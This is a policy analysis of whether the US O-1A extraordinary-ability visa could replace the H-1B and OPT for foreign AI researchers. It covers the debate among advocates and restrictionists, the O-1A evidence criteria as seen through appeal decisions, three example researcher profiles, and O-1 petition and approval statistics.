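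Prospective students also consider whether they will be able to work after graduating. For someone choosing between Pittsburgh and Toronto, a $70,000 charge for the first year of work makes Pittsburgh less attractive. Clemens and his coauthors expect the new restrictions to deter many people from coming to study at all. Relying on the O-1A while discouraging students would therefore shrink the visa's own supply of candidates. The damage would take years to appear because doctorates are long. O-1A numbers could even rise at first, as employers moved researchers already in the country onto the visa, so an early increase would fit both this view and the optimistic one.

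The O-1A gives students little assurance that they will be able to stay in the United States. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University argues in *Immigration Policy and AI* that most top AI talent wants to come permanently and needs a realistic path to long-term status. A student starting a doctorate cannot know whether she will have an extraordinary record five or six years later, though she can be far more confident of finishing the degree and getting OPT.

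Clemens and his coauthors also find that most foreign STEM graduates went into OPT, while about 14 percent moved directly to an H-1B. Only about one in 200 went directly to any other temporary work visa, a group that includes the O-1A. Using the O-1A as a first job visa for new graduates would therefore be close to an untested policy. The low share doesn't prove that the rest would have failed to qualify, since most had no reason to try.

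Universities and scientific societies share many of these concerns, and the universities' association sued over the $100,000 payment. Milliken (2025) of the American Institute of Physics warned in *Policy primer* that the payment would probably lead many employers to stop hiring from abroad. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applies the argument to AI and criticizes the administration for seeming indifferent to how its immigration rules affect the industry.

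The Institute for Progress still supports talent-based routes. Neufeld wants Congress to create an office to identify and recruit leading foreign scientists, with 80 green cards a year set aside for the purpose. He also supports conditional green cards for people from allied countries who work in critical fields. The small figure of 80 reflects his view that such programs would bring in a few established scientists while universities continued to bring in nearly everyone else.

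An advocate of the O-1A could answer that students build a record as they study. Machine-learning students publish at conferences throughout the doctorate, and some write influential papers before they graduate. The F-1 student visa is still available and has no cap, so the government could keep universities open to unproven students and require a record only when they finish. How well this would work depends on how USCIS judges the record of a typical new PhD.

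### Restriction is right even if nothing takes its place

Advocates of restriction see no need for the O-1A to replace the restricted routes. They argue that work visas should fill gaps in the American workforce, and that the H-1B and OPT instead let employers pass over American workers. On this view, an AI company that loses access to a foreign graduate should hire or train an American.

Ron Hira, a political scientist at Howard University, gave Congress a detailed version of the argument, proposing three tests for any temporary work program (Hira, 2021): it should bring in people who complement American workers, protect those people from exploitation, and be simple enough for employers to use. In his view, the H-1B passes only the last. Most employers do not have to look for an American first, and they can pay at the two lowest official wage levels, which he puts at 20 to 40 percent below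 the local median. H-1B workers can change jobs, but the risk of doing so makes it hard to bargain for higher pay.

Defenders of the H-1B often blame these problems on outsourcing firms. Hira replied that in fiscal year 2019 Amazon and Microsoft each had at least three-quarters of their certified H-1B positions at the two lowest wage levels. Hira took the ages and degrees of H-1B workers as a sign that employers were classifying experienced people as beginners, rather than filling the junior jobs those levels are meant for. In fiscal year 2018, 70 percent of approved H-1B petitions were for people aged 30 or over, and most H-1B workers had advanced degrees. The economists cited earlier still disagree on whether H-1B workers earn less than comparable Americans.

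Hira was harsher about OPT, which he compared to an H-1B program without rules. OPT has no minimum wage of its own and does not require employers to recruit Americans. Employers also do not owe federal payroll taxes on OPT workers, so a foreign graduate can cost less than an American classmate on the same salary. Hira argued that one year was enough for practical training and that DHS should end the STEM extension.

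The administration has gone further with the proposed OPT fees, which the Department of Homeland Security defends partly as protection for American workers. USCIS director Joseph Edlow said in August 2025 that the government should make it "abundantly difficult" for students to expect to stay and work after their visas expire. Clemens and his coauthors quote this as evidence that the government wants fewer foreign graduates in the workforce. If that is the goal, it would be partly defeated if many graduates moved from OPT to the O-1A.

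Supporters of restriction also make a long-run argument. Matloff believes that foreign recruitment holds down pay in technical fields and pushes talented Americans into better-paid work such as finance and law, which he calls an "internal brain drain". Trump's proclamation calls this effect a national security threat. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, points out that 72 percent of American STEM graduates work outside STEM occupations and sees no sign of a shortage. It acknowledges that some may have left for higher pay. That would fit Matloff's account, but it would also mean that those graduates are not looking for research jobs.

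The security case has two parts. The proclamation focuses on investigations of outsourcing companies for visa fraud and money laundering. The other part is the worry that foreign researchers, especially from China, will take sensitive knowledge home. Simon (2026) addresses this in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, written for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank. He accepts that intellectual property theft and illicit technology transfer are real problems, but recommends controls on specific sensitive fields over broad limits on students. The O-1A does not resolve the worry about technology transfer, because an exceptional researcher at a leading laboratory has access to more valuable knowledge than an average one.

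It is unclear how much of this applies to AI research. The proclamation's examples are mostly about IT outsourcing, layoffs at software companies and unemployment among recent computer science graduates. People who can design new training methods work in a different labor market. A flat OPT fee would be the same across these markets, and it would cost an honest doctoral graduate as much as someone with a sham job.

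Critics of the H-1B also want different things, but neither Hira's position nor the Economic Policy Institute's amounts to wanting fewer foreign scientists. Hira would set the minimum wage for H-1B workers at the local median or higher, require employers to recruit Americans first and give priority to the highest salaries. Well-paid researchers would have little trouble with most of these rules. Hira also said that skilled immigrants contribute greatly to the country, and objected that temporary programs had come to dominate a system that should rely on permanent immigration. The Economic Policy Institute calls the H-1B an important pathway and supports the weighted lottery as an improvement, though not the best one available.

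A large increase in O-1A use could bring the same criticism to that visa. *Winning the Global Race for Artificial Intelligence Expertise* lists the O-1 as a category for the top of the field that requires no labor certification, so employers do not have to show that they looked for an American. Critics tolerate this because the standard is high. When the startup PassRight offered to screen people for O-1 visas and connect them with sponsors, Matloff told Study International that he strongly supported the visa, but only for "the truly outstanding talents". If the O-1A took in most of the PhDs now using OPT, it could no longer be defended on the grounds that its standard is high.

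### Visas are not what decides where people work

Another view is that immigration rules are secondary, because people move for pay, interesting work, good colleagues and family, and a visa only permits a move they already want to make. An AI researcher may also need thousands of specialized chips for her experiments, and few employers can provide that many. She might accept a bad visa to work for one of those employers and ignore a good visa from a country with no comparable employer.

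Simon comes closest to this position. He argues that talent gives a country an advantage only when its institutions can turn skill into knowledge and products, so the United States and China are competing through their research systems. He says Chinese students came to America for freedom of inquiry, leading research communities and closeness to technology companies that China could not match. Of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019, 83 percent were still in the United States in 2023, despite facing one of the longest green card queues. This suggests that people will put up with a lot of immigration difficulty for the right job.

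If so, the choice between an O-1A and an H-1B matters less than either side of the debate assumes. Researchers with a strong reason to be in the United States will find some way to stay, and others will leave even with a green card. By the same reasoning, better laboratories and salaries in China or Europe would draw people away regardless of US visa policy. Simon reports that China has been working harder to attract researchers home and improve its research environment as access to American training narrows.

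Companies can also employ researchers abroad. FWD.us (2025), an advocacy group that supports more immigration, warns that companies unable to hire on H-1Bs would probably send work overseas, and expects the $100,000 payment to have the same effect. An AI company with an office in London could employ a candidate there who couldn't get a US visa, and lose little of her research. But the United States would lose her taxes, the training she would have given colleagues and any startup she might have founded.

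Hira holds almost the opposite view of offshoring. He quotes an Indian official who called the H-1B "the outsourcing visa" in 2007, because Indian firms used it to learn a client's work in America and then move that work to India. Both accounts can be true because they describe different employers. An outsourcing firm needs some staff in the United States to move jobs out, so fewer visas could slow offshoring. An AI laboratory that wants a particular scientist will hire her wherever the law allows.

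The weakness of this position is that a visa is also a legal requirement, so no salary or supply of chips helps someone the government will not admit. Pay and opportunity explain the choices of people who have several countries open to them, but a researcher who loses her status has to leave even if she would rather stay. Simon himself counts weaker immigration pathways for skilled people among the main dangers to the American research system, and recommends staying open to foreign students outside sensitive fields.

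### Where the views part

These writers disagree about five matters, and evidence can help with each.

Mercer's argument works if the researchers who matter have strong enough records to qualify for an O-1A by the time they need a visa. Neufeld assumes that many do not. Who is right depends on how USCIS applies the O-1A criteria, especially whether it accepts the usual achievements of a new machine-learning PhD. It also depends on which researchers matter, since a senior scientist usually has a much stronger record than a new graduate.

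Congress has not capped the O-1, but the number of qualified people, the cost of preparing a petition and the willingness of USCIS to approve it still limit how many people can use it. Today's volume might be enough for a few hundred leading scientists, but not for a large share of the people who now use the H-1B. Matloff would see enough growth to cover that share as a sign that standards had slipped.

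Optimists have to show that O-1A holders, including those born in India and China, can keep renewing the visa until they get a green card. If CSET is right that most top AI talent wants to settle in the US, a visa that leaves people waiting decades for a green card may not attract them even when they qualify.

People who cannot get an O-1A might take a university job, move to another country, work for an American company abroad or leave research. Hira would count it as a success if an American got the job instead, while FWD.us expects the job to move abroad. Migration records can show which of these outcomes is most common, but it is hard to tell from them whether someone left because of a visa problem or a better offer.

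Simon rejects the view that a few stars produce most of the progress and that the country can therefore turn away many ordinary researchers with little loss. He describes laboratories as teams in which graduate students and postdocs write code, run experiments and teach, and he sees little sign that the government is investing enough to replace them. The loss also depends on how many Americans would enter the field if employers had fewer foreign candidates, and how soon they could do the same work. Even if the loss were known precisely, Hira and Neufeld could still disagree about whether to put faster research ahead of better prospects for American graduates.

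## Who qualifies for the O-1A

The O-1A is for scientists among the "small percentage who have arisen to the very top of the field". An employer or agent files a petition with an advisory opinion from someone who knows the field, and must prove that the scientist has either a major international prize or at least three of eight kinds of achievement. If they do, a USCIS officer judges whether the whole record puts the scientist at the top of the field. The full regulation is in *8 CFR 214.2(o)*, a reference copy from NAFSA, an association of international educators. Artists, including chefs, use a different branch of the O-1 with a lower standard, "distinction", so their success with the visa is weak evidence of a scientist's chances.

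Published appeals give the clearest picture of what officers reject. An employer whose petition is denied can appeal to USCIS's Administrative Appeals Office. AAO Explorer, a website that summarizes the office's decisions, covers 288 O-1 appeals in *O-1 I-129 Petition*. The office sent 11 of them back for a new decision. That small share makes the visa look harder to get than it is, because appeals involve only petitions that officers have already denied. USCIS approved about 94 percent of the O petitions it decided in fiscal year 2025, including those for artists, according to Chowdhury's *Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?* (2026).

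Appeals over the EB-1A green card are also useful, since its criteria are similar. But the immigration lawyer Kulen explains in *For Founders, the O-1A and EB-1A Question Is No Longer "Which One?"* that officers have judged EB-1A petitions more strictly since 2025. An EB-1A denial therefore does not prove that an O-1A petition would have failed.

### The petition and the advisory opinion

A researcher cannot petition for herself, and a foreign employer must file through a US agent. The petition includes her contract, or a summary of an oral one, and a description of the work with its start and end dates. If she will work for several employers at once, each must file separately unless an agent files for all of them.

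Since January 2025, USCIS guidance has stated that a researcher's own company can petition for her if it is a separate legal entity, such as a corporation. The American Immigration Lawyers Association's *Updated USCIS Guidance for O Visa Petition Adjudications* (2025) expected this to help applicants if officers followed it as written. The researcher still needs a real job at the company. In April 2026, the appeals office turned down a technology company's vice president, noting unresolved contradictions about whether the company employed the person.

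The advisory opinion comes from a US peer group, which can be a single expert. For an AI researcher, a senior American professor in the same specialty would be an obvious choice. The opinion covers the work and the person's qualifications, but a group with no objection can simply write a letter saying so. USCIS does not have to follow the opinion, but a petition without a valid one can fail however good the candidate is. In May 2025 the appeals office rejected a petition for an archaeologist without considering the person's achievements, because the letters came from experts in Turkey and a Turkish-American community organization with no expertise in archaeology.

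The job must also continue the work in which the person excelled. In April 2026 the appeals office told officers to consider whether coaching would meet this requirement for a champion badminton player. An AI scientist who moves into sales or investment could face the same question. According to the law firm BAL, USCIS updated its guidance in January 2025 to include an example of someone changing occupations within a technological field. Moving from a university laboratory to a company's research team should not be a problem.

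### Two kinds of evidence most researchers have

A prize on the scale of the Nobel satisfies the evidence requirement by itself. The Turing Award, computing's highest honor, would presumably count, but very few people who need a temporary visa have one. Everyone else needs at least three of the eight kinds of evidence.

Most AI researchers can prove authorship of scholarly articles. The regulation sets no minimum number of papers or citations. According to AAO Explorer, two co-authored journal articles were enough in a January 2023 appeal. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, while the regulation refers to "professional journals, or other major media". A careful petitioner will explain that these conferences peer-review papers and reject most of them, since officers may be used to fields where a conference paper is just a talk.

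Junior researchers can also meet the criterion for judging other people's work, because the large conferences recruit doctoral students and postdocs as reviewers. The employer has to prove that the researcher completed the reviews. In March 2026 a drug company lost on this point because it submitted only the emails inviting its scientist to review manuscripts, according to AAO Explorer. The co-founder and chief technology officer of an AI company lost on it in May 2025. USCIS had accepted his judging, but the appeals office withdrew that finding because it found only an invitation to judge a competition, which left him with none of the eight criteria, AAO Explorer reports.

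Articles and reviewing give a typical researcher two kinds of evidence, one short of the three required. Many of the failed petitions established only these two. According to AAO Explorer, the appeals office accepted only these two for a postdoc studying eye disease in 2023, and it has done the same for several other researchers since.

### Original contributions of major significance

The obvious third criterion for a scientist is an original contribution of major significance to the field. Petitioners and officers dispute this kind of evidence most often on appeal. MeritDraft's *dismissed O-1A Case* reproduces a February 2024 decision that shows what the appeals office expects. A semiconductor company had petitioned for an engineer who built a machine-learning model to predict a chip's size, power and speed from a description of its design. His two most-cited papers had seven and four citations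 when the company filed.

The company argued that he had published in highly ranked journals and was first author on all but one of his papers. The appeals office answered that a journal's ranking reflects citations to the journal as a whole, and that every paper has a first author. The company also claimed that his citations had risen 170 percent in the five months after it filed, but the office replied that a person has to qualify on the day of filing. Several experts had written that his work would benefit the industry. The office wanted evidence that it had already done so.

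A higher citation count is not enough without context. The drug company's scientist had 193 citations and a top 1 percent ranking from a citation database, and still failed. The appeals office found that her employer had not explained what the numbers meant in her field, and that the expert letters were too general. A March 2025 decision on an AI scientist's EB-1A petition, summarized by Visalytics, treated the citations as average for the field. AI papers attract so many citations that a count considered impressive in another science may be ordinary in AI.

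A strong petition compares each paper with others from the same specialty and year, and includes letters from people who have used the work. According to AAO Explorer, the appeals office reversed an officer's finding against a principal research engineer seeking an EB-1A in October 2022. It did so because the letters explained how the engineer's contributions had affected the field and the writers' own research. The University of Arizona asks for six to ten expert letters on this point alone. For an AI researcher, the best letter might come from a laboratory that trains its models with her method. Widely used code could also count, particularly if the petition identifies who uses it and what they have built with it.

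### Role and pay

A researcher can also cite a critical or essential role at an organization with a distinguished reputation. The semiconductor company pointed out that its engineer was one of five people with his job title among its 343 US employees. The appeals office replied that a rare job title did not distinguish him from the other four, and that it needed specific information about what he had done. The company had supplied an explanation from its lawyer, but no detailed letter from anyone who had worked with him.

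An AI researcher at a leading laboratory can easily prove the laboratory's reputation, but may struggle to show that their own role, among hundreds, was critical to it. A researcher at a startup can easily show that their role was critical, but may struggle to prove the company's reputation. In either case, the researcher must already hold the role or have held it in the past, so an offer letter describing important future duties is not enough.

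Future pay can meet the high-salary criterion, because the regulation accepts a salary that the researcher "will command". A student who has never had a full-time job can therefore use a signed offer from an AI company. New PhDs often already meet the criteria for published articles and reviewing, so a high enough offer could give them the third criterion they need.

The offered pay has to be high compared with pay in similar jobs. The semiconductor engineer received $217,000 a year, including bonuses and shares. The appeals office found that this fell within the range at comparable companies, where some software engineers made as much as $539,000. His $150,000 base salary was 22 percent below the $193,000 that the Labor Department listed for the most senior software developers in his area. An AI company's offer of $220,000 in base salary and $180,000 a year in shares would exceed that benchmark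 by 14 percent if only the base is counted, or by more than 100 percent if both are. The same offer might be ordinary among scientists at other leading AI laboratories. The choice of comparison matters as much as the amount, and the appeals office criticized the semiconductor company for choosing a narrow set of competitors.

### Awards, memberships and press

The other three kinds of evidence are rarer among young researchers. Awards must be nationally or internationally recognized for excellence in the field. In the drug company's case, the appeals office rejected a postdoctoral fellowship and a student presentation prize because the employer had described the organizations that gave them without proving that the field recognized the awards. A best-paper award at a major AI conference has a better chance of qualifying. The award should name the researcher as a winner. In a May 2026 EB-1A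 case, the office refused to credit a data scientist with two awards that did not name him, according to AAO Explorer.

Memberships count only if the association requires outstanding achievements and recognized experts choose the members. Societies that anyone in the field can join do not qualify. The appeals office rejected an AI researcher's memberships for this reason in December 2024, in a decision reproduced as MeritDraft's *dismissed EB-1A*. Election as a fellow of a major scientific society would be much stronger evidence, but it usually comes late in a career.

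Founders sometimes cite their place in a startup accelerator, a program that gives young companies money and advice, as evidence that they qualify. The AI company's co-founder claimed his accelerator's $500,000 investment as an award and his place in the program as a membership, but the appeals office accepted neither claim.

Press coverage counts only if it is about the researcher and her work. A scientific paper that cites her does not count, according to an AAO Explorer summary of a 2024 appeal, and neither does an article that briefly mentions her as one of several founders. News articles about AI research usually focus on a company or a model, so a researcher can contribute to a system that gets worldwide coverage and still have no article that qualifies.

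Petitioners can offer comparable evidence when the eight standard kinds do not readily apply to their occupation. Under guidance from 2020, they must still provide three kinds and explain which standard kind each substitute replaces, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS issues policy alert updating guidance on O visas*. An engineer who writes confidential reports could submit evidence of the reports' influence in place of published articles, but would have to explain why publishing is not a normal part of the job.

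### The judgment on the whole record

Submitting three kinds of evidence does not guarantee approval. In a 1994 notice, immigration officials described them as "merely the mechanism to establish whether the standard has been met". The officer still has to decide whether the person has sustained national or international acclaim and belongs at the top of the field. A researcher can therefore meet a criterion with routine work and then get little credit for it.

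The closest published example for AI is a machine-learning scientist's EB-1A appeal from May 2026. He had 3,119 citations and more than 60 peer reviews over four years, and USCIS accepted his evidence on reviewing, articles, contributions and salary. The appeals office still dismissed the appeal, according to AAO Explorer. His evidence did not show how his reviewing differed from ordinary participation, and it did not separate out citations to his own papers. His recommenders also did not compare him with leading people in the field.

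It is unclear how often officers would treat a similar O-1A petition this way. The recent O-1A appeals that AAO Explorer summarizes ended before the judgment on the whole record, usually because the person had fewer than three kinds of evidence. But an employer would be unwise to file with only three kinds and assume that the officer won't go on to judge the whole record.

### What the recent guidance changed

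The eight kinds of evidence have not changed, but USCIS has changed its advice on how to prove them. In January 2022 it published examples for people in science and engineering in an appendix to its officers' manual. The appeals office still cited the appendix in the February 2024 semiconductor case. Officers can also give credit to a researcher named on a competitive government grant, according to a law firm's note, *USCIS Updates Guidance for O-1 Petitions with a Focus on STEM Fields*.

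The law firm Miller Mayer's *USCIS Issues New Guidance on EB-1 'Extraordinary Ability' Eligibility Criteria* (2024) describes the October 2024 guidance as applying to the EB-1A, though some accounts treat it as an O-1 change. The guidance allowed credit for team awards and past memberships, and removed language suggesting that press coverage had to demonstrate the value of the person's work. An O-1A petitioner can cite it as a sensible reading of similar language, but officers have no clear duty to apply it to the O-1A.

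The January 2025 guidance applies to the O-1A. It added examples of evidence for people in AI, advanced computing and biotechnology, according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Policy Manual Guidance on O-1 Nonimmigrants of Extraordinary Ability*. When officers judge the whole record, they can also consider a detailed letter from an interested government agency about the person's acclaim, but the letter does not replace one of the three kinds of evidence.

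The same guidance made extensions more flexible by allowing a researcher who begins a new project, or a new phase of the same research, up to three more years. Researchers continuing the same work get one year at a time. But USCIS also made approval less certain by removing two sentences that had told officers not to deny an extension solely because the project or employer had changed.

The January 2025 changes came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but AILA confirmed two weeks later that the guidance remained in effect. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists no later change to the general O-1 guidance. It does list an August 2025 change to the O-1A guidance, but that change concerned transgender athletes and does not affect researchers. The 2022 and 2025 examples therefore still appear to apply.

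In August 2026 USCIS told officers that they could deny an incomplete application without first asking for the missing evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Seeking US visa?* (2026). Open Magazine's *US Visa Rules Just Got Tougher* warned that applicants might not get a chance to fix an omission later. The semiconductor company did get that chance, but USCIS still denied its petition. An employer that now submits an invitation to review, planning to send proof of the review later, may never get to do so.

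### Three researchers under the test

The judgments below are based on the appeals and illustrate how three common AI careers might fare. A different officer or a better-documented petition could change any of the outcomes.

| Evidence | New PhD, four main-conference papers | Second-year postdoc, one highly cited paper | Research engineer, influential unpublished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
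| Judging | Likely | Likely, with completed reviews | Possible |
| Original contributions | Possible | Likely, with strong letters | Possible, if users can describe the work |
| Critical role | Unlikely | Possible | Likely, with a detailed letter |
| High pay | Possible, with an exceptional offer | Unlikely | Likely at a top company, unlikely at a nonprofit |
| Awards, memberships and press | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

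A new PhD who has published four papers at leading conferences and reviewed for two of those conferences has two of the three kinds of evidence she needs, scholarly articles and judging. Her papers are recent, so few people have had time to cite them or build on them. If she joins a startup for $140,000 and shares that may never be worth anything, she will probably fail because she lacks a third kind. If a leading AI company offers her $400,000 a year, her salary could count as the third, but an officer might still decide that four papers and some reviewing are normal for a good doctoral graduate. Her case would be much stronger if another laboratory had adopted her method or she had won a best-paper award.

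Her chance of an O-1A may therefore depend as much on her employer's budget as on her research. This partly supports Mercer's claim that companies can already bring in the people they most want, at least for rich companies. Neufeld's objection still largely holds, because the classmate who joins the startup may be just as talented. The startup could hire her on OPT and file a year or two later, once her work has had time to gain influence. Under the October 2026 proposal, that delay would come with a $70,000 fee.

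The postdoc works in a university laboratory and is first author of a paper that other researchers have cited 1,200 times in two years. If his petition shows that few papers from the same year and specialty have been cited as often, and includes letters from groups in several countries that use his technique, he has good evidence of an original contribution, in addition to his articles and reviewing. He would then be a stronger candidate than the new PhD, even though his salary is a fraction of hers.

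His greatest risk is how his record will be judged as a whole. MeritDraft's *dismissed EB-1A Case* reproduces an undated decision about a scientist who had the required three kinds of evidence. The appeals office found that scientist's reviewing and publishing routine for a postdoc, and compared him unfavorably with the scientists who had recommended him. Letters from famous professors can likewise hurt an applicant's case unless they explain what he has done that others at his stage have not. He also needs a willing employer. Louisiana State University, for example, uses the O-1 only when a person is clearly eligible and another category, such as the H-1B, is impractical, according to LSU's *O-1 Visa Status*.

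The research engineer has spent four years on tests that reveal whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Several developers have changed their models because of her results, but most of the results are confidential and she has published almost nothing. At a leading AI company, she could probably prove a critical role with a detailed letter from the head of her team, and high pay with her contract. She would still need to meet a third criterion. She might do so by reviewing for a conference workshop, which would be easier to prove than a contribution based on confidential results.

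At a nonprofit evaluator (an organization that tests other companies' models), her critical role might be even clearer, since it may have only a few dozen staff. But she would have to prove that the organization has a distinguished reputation, and she probably couldn't show that her pay is high enough. Her best case would combine the role, completed reviews, and an original contribution supported by letters from the developers. A government agency that used her tests could also write to USCIS. If confidentiality agreements prevent the developers and the agency from describing what they changed, her petition could be weaker than that of a graduate student whose papers have had much less effect.

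### Does the test reward documentation over ability?

Critics argue that a determined applicant can assemble the three kinds of evidence without being exceptional. An applicant can volunteer as a judge at a minor competition, pay to enter an obscure award and arrange a flattering article. These may look like achievements even if their main purpose was to get the visa. Companies now offer to build professional profiles that meet the O-1 criteria, and successful applicants advertise their approvals on social media, sometimes crediting the businesses that helped them.

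Immigration lawyers reply that USCIS examines petitions more closely than these advertisements imply. Johnson Myalil, a lawyer in northern Virginia, told Chowdhury that a few weak cases had been approved, but that it was wrong to suggest people could get the visa by "padding resumes". He wants promoters of these methods to leave legal advice to lawyers. Lawyers compete with the profile builders for clients, so Myalil has some interest in this view.

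Published appeal decisions support his view of the crudest ways to pad a petition. An applicant who buys an award still has to prove that the field recognizes it, and the appeals office has rejected real scientific fellowships for lack of such proof. It has also rejected mere invitations to judge and brief mentions in the press. But these decisions can't show how often padding works, because petitions that USCIS approves never reach the appeals office. The high approval rate doesn't show this either, since it could result from lenient officers or from lawyers discouraging weak candidates from filing.

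Padding is most likely to work when the activity is real. A researcher who reviews 20 papers because her lawyer suggested it has still judged other people's work, and her motives don't matter under the regulation. Many scientists would consider this reviewing a useful service to the field, but it becomes a problem if an officer treats it as a sign of eminence. Judging the whole record lets officers discount activities that almost anyone in the field could take on. It also gives them more discretion, which makes the result harder to predict for honest applicants.

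The test can also fail by turning away people who have the achievements but not the documents. The drug company's scientist had two accepted kinds of evidence, her articles and her role. If she had completed the reviews that journals asked her to do, a few emails confirming them might have given her a third. The semiconductor engineer might have come closer if his manager, instead of the company's lawyer, had explained his work.

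This gives an advantage to people with experienced lawyers and employers willing to spend weeks on a petition. Software may reduce the time and expense. MeritDraft, the site that reproduces appeal decisions, also sells a service that it advertises as generating a first petition draft "in minutes". That could help a small company present a strong candidate well. It could also make it easier to present a weak candidate as a strong one, and officers would then have more well-written but weak petitions to identify.

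Neufeld objects that researchers have talent before they have a record to prove it. Cheaper petition drafting does not solve this problem, because citations, independent use of a researcher's method and election to learned societies all take time.

AI companies keep many of their training methods confidential, which can also make it hard for their researchers to document their contributions. An engineer may have improved a model that millions of people use without publishing anything about it. Her employer can describe the work in a letter to USCIS, but it may not want to put trade secrets in a government file. Letters from outside experts would carry more weight as evidence of a contribution to the field, but those experts may not know what she did.

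Individual credit is hard to establish on large teams, even when the work is public. A technical report on a leading AI model can list hundreds of authors, often in alphabetical order, and newspapers name the company rather than the people. Each author can cite the report as a scholarly article, but has to prove separately which part of the result was hers. A senior colleague can do this in a detailed letter, for instance by explaining that the applicant designed the method that stopped training runs from crashing. An applicant who made 50 other people's work fit together will find her contribution harder to prove, although a laboratory may value her just as much.

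## How many researchers the O-1A could take

The O-1A has no cap, so its size depends on how many people qualify and how many petitions employers and USCIS can handle. It would have to grow more than ninefold to replace the H-1B for everyone who now wins a place in the lottery. AI researchers with doctorates are a much smaller group. About 2,000 foreign nationals finish American doctorates in computing each year, and the O-1A has already grown by more than that in a single year.

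### What USCIS has counted

The most detailed figures for the O-1A alone come from USCIS's *STEM-Related Petition Trends*, which stops at fiscal year 2023.

| Fiscal year | Petitions received | Petitions approved | Approved for STEM jobs | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,420 | 4,810 | 2,130 | 91% |
| 2019 | 7,540 | 6,670 | 3,270 | 93% |
| 2020 | 7,780 | 6,680 | 3,400 | 90% |
| 2021 | 7,710 | 7,320 | 3,550 | 91% |
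| 2022 | 9,970 | 9,120 | 4,570 | 94% |
| 2023 | 10,010 | 9,490 | 4,560 | 92% |

About half the approvals are for STEM jobs, which include biologists and chemists as well as AI researchers. The rest go mostly to athletes, business people and others outside science. STEM approvals barely changed between 2022 and 2023, going from 4,570 to 4,560 in the same fact sheet's table. A heading in the fact sheet mistakenly gives a 33 percent rise, though the text under it describes the two figures as almost the same.

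USCIS's later figures combine the O-1A with visas for artists and for the support staff who travel with performers and athletes. Employers filed 33,808 petitions in this wider O class in fiscal year 2025, up from 20,674 in 2021, and USCIS approved 29,733, according to Chowdhury. Espinoza Jaen's *How Many O-1 Visas Are Issued Per Year?*, published by the law firm Manifest Law, reports another 21,321 approvals between October 2025 and June 2026. At that pace, approvals would total about 28,400 for the full year, slightly fewer than the year before. So the $100,000 H-1B payment had not produced a visible surge in O approvals by June 2026, although the number of undecided petitions may have been growing.

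The number of recent O-1A approvals has to be estimated. In 2021 the O-1A made up 38 percent of all O approvals. The same share of the 2025 total would be about 11,300 approvals, perhaps 5,500 of them for STEM jobs. This estimate may be too high, because the pandemic kept many performers at home in 2021, which raised the O-1A's share. It may also be too low if technology companies have used the visa more since then. Either way, Neufeld's round figure of 10,000 is close enough for the comparisons below.

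### Why approvals overcount people

If a laboratory hires a researcher on an O-1A, a rival hires her away two years later, and the rival then extends her stay twice, USCIS will have approved four petitions for one person.

H-1B totals also overstate the number of new workers, since only 35 percent of approvals in fiscal year 2025 were for initial employment. If the O-1A had the same mix, the 4,560 STEM approvals in 2023 would include about 1,600 new people. The O-1A share could be lower, because many extensions last only a year and have to be renewed more often, or higher, because a growing category has a larger proportion of newcomers. Either way, the number of scientists and engineers who start on the visa each year is probably well below 4,560.

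Counts of visas issued abroad have different flaws. Consulates issued 19,457 O-1 visas in fiscal year 2024, 57 percent more than in 2013, according to USAFacts' *What is a visa?* That total includes artists and people who already had O-1 status but needed a new visa to travel. It excludes students who change from F-1 to O-1A without leaving the country, the move that matters most for replacing OPT and the H-1B.

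### What a high approval rate means

USCIS calculates the O-1A approval rate by dividing approvals by the petitions it finished in the year. Employers and their lawyers choose which petitions to file, so a rate above 90 percent doesn't show that the visa is easy to get. Law360's *Immigration Policy Changes Are A Boon To STEM Employers* notes that employers sponsor people for the O-1A far more sparingly than for other visas because the standard is high.

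Suppose a company has 100 foreign researchers, 25 of whom meet the O-1A standard. Its lawyer files for 27 people, including all 25, and USCIS approves only those 25. The approval rate is 93 percent, although three-quarters of the company's researchers do not qualify. The rate would be the same if 75 met the standard, the lawyer filed for 81, and USCIS approved the 75.

For a researcher with a borderline record, the outcome of doubtful cases is a better guide. Between October 2025 and June 2026, officers asked for more evidence in 24 percent of the O petitions they decided, according to Espinoza Jaen, and approved two-thirds of those. Subtracting these cases from the total gives an approval rate of almost 99 percent for the rest. The figures include artists, but they suggest that a new PhD who is asked for more evidence has about a one-in-three chance of refusal. Her odds may be worse since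 August 2026, because officers can now deny an incomplete petition without first asking for more evidence.

Officers have also become somewhat more demanding. According to Manifest Law, requests for evidence fell from 30 percent of O-1 cases in 2020 to 18.7 percent in part of fiscal year 2025, but then rose again. Espinoza Jaen reports in *USCIS Releases Third Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026* that the approval rate for O petitions fell from 94.6 percent in early 2025 to 91.0 percent in April to June 2026. This small drop means the share of failed petitions rose from about one in 18 to one in 11.

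Caution also stops people from filing petitions that would succeed. In June 2024, scientific societies, university associations and policy groups wrote to USCIS that many top scientists and their employers may not realize the O-1A is open to them. The letter, the American Chemical Society's *Revisions to the USCIS Policy Manual* (2024), adds that engineers hesitate to apply because they usually stop at a master's degree and do applied work. Milliken, Neufeld and Nice, in *Using Existing International STEM Talent Policies to Advance U.S. Industrial Policy*, likewise say some talent routes are little used because they are new or poorly understood. All these sources favor wider use of the visas, but if they are right, the number of petitions is a poor guide to how many researchers could qualify.

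### What happened after the 2022 guidance

In January 2022, USCIS published examples of evidence for scientists and engineers, which makes fiscal year 2022 a rough test of how much O-1A use grows when the rules become clearer. Petitions rose 29 percent, from 7,710 to 9,970. The approval rate did not fall, which suggests that most of the additional petitions were not weak. Law360 had predicted that employers might file for people whose cases they once considered marginal, and if they did, USCIS approved most of those petitions.

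The growth did not continue in 2023, when employers filed only 40 more petitions than in 2022. Clearer rules may have brought in people who already qualified, after which the number of new candidates returned to normal.

Some of the 2022 increase would have happened without the guidance. The fiscal year began in October 2021, almost four months before the guidance came out. Temporary visas of all kinds fell sharply during the pandemic and then rebounded, according to the Migration Policy Institute. O-1A petitions had been flat from 2019 to 2021, and part of the jump looks like catching up. Petitions had also risen faster in 2019 than they did in 2022, growing 39 percent three years before the guidance.

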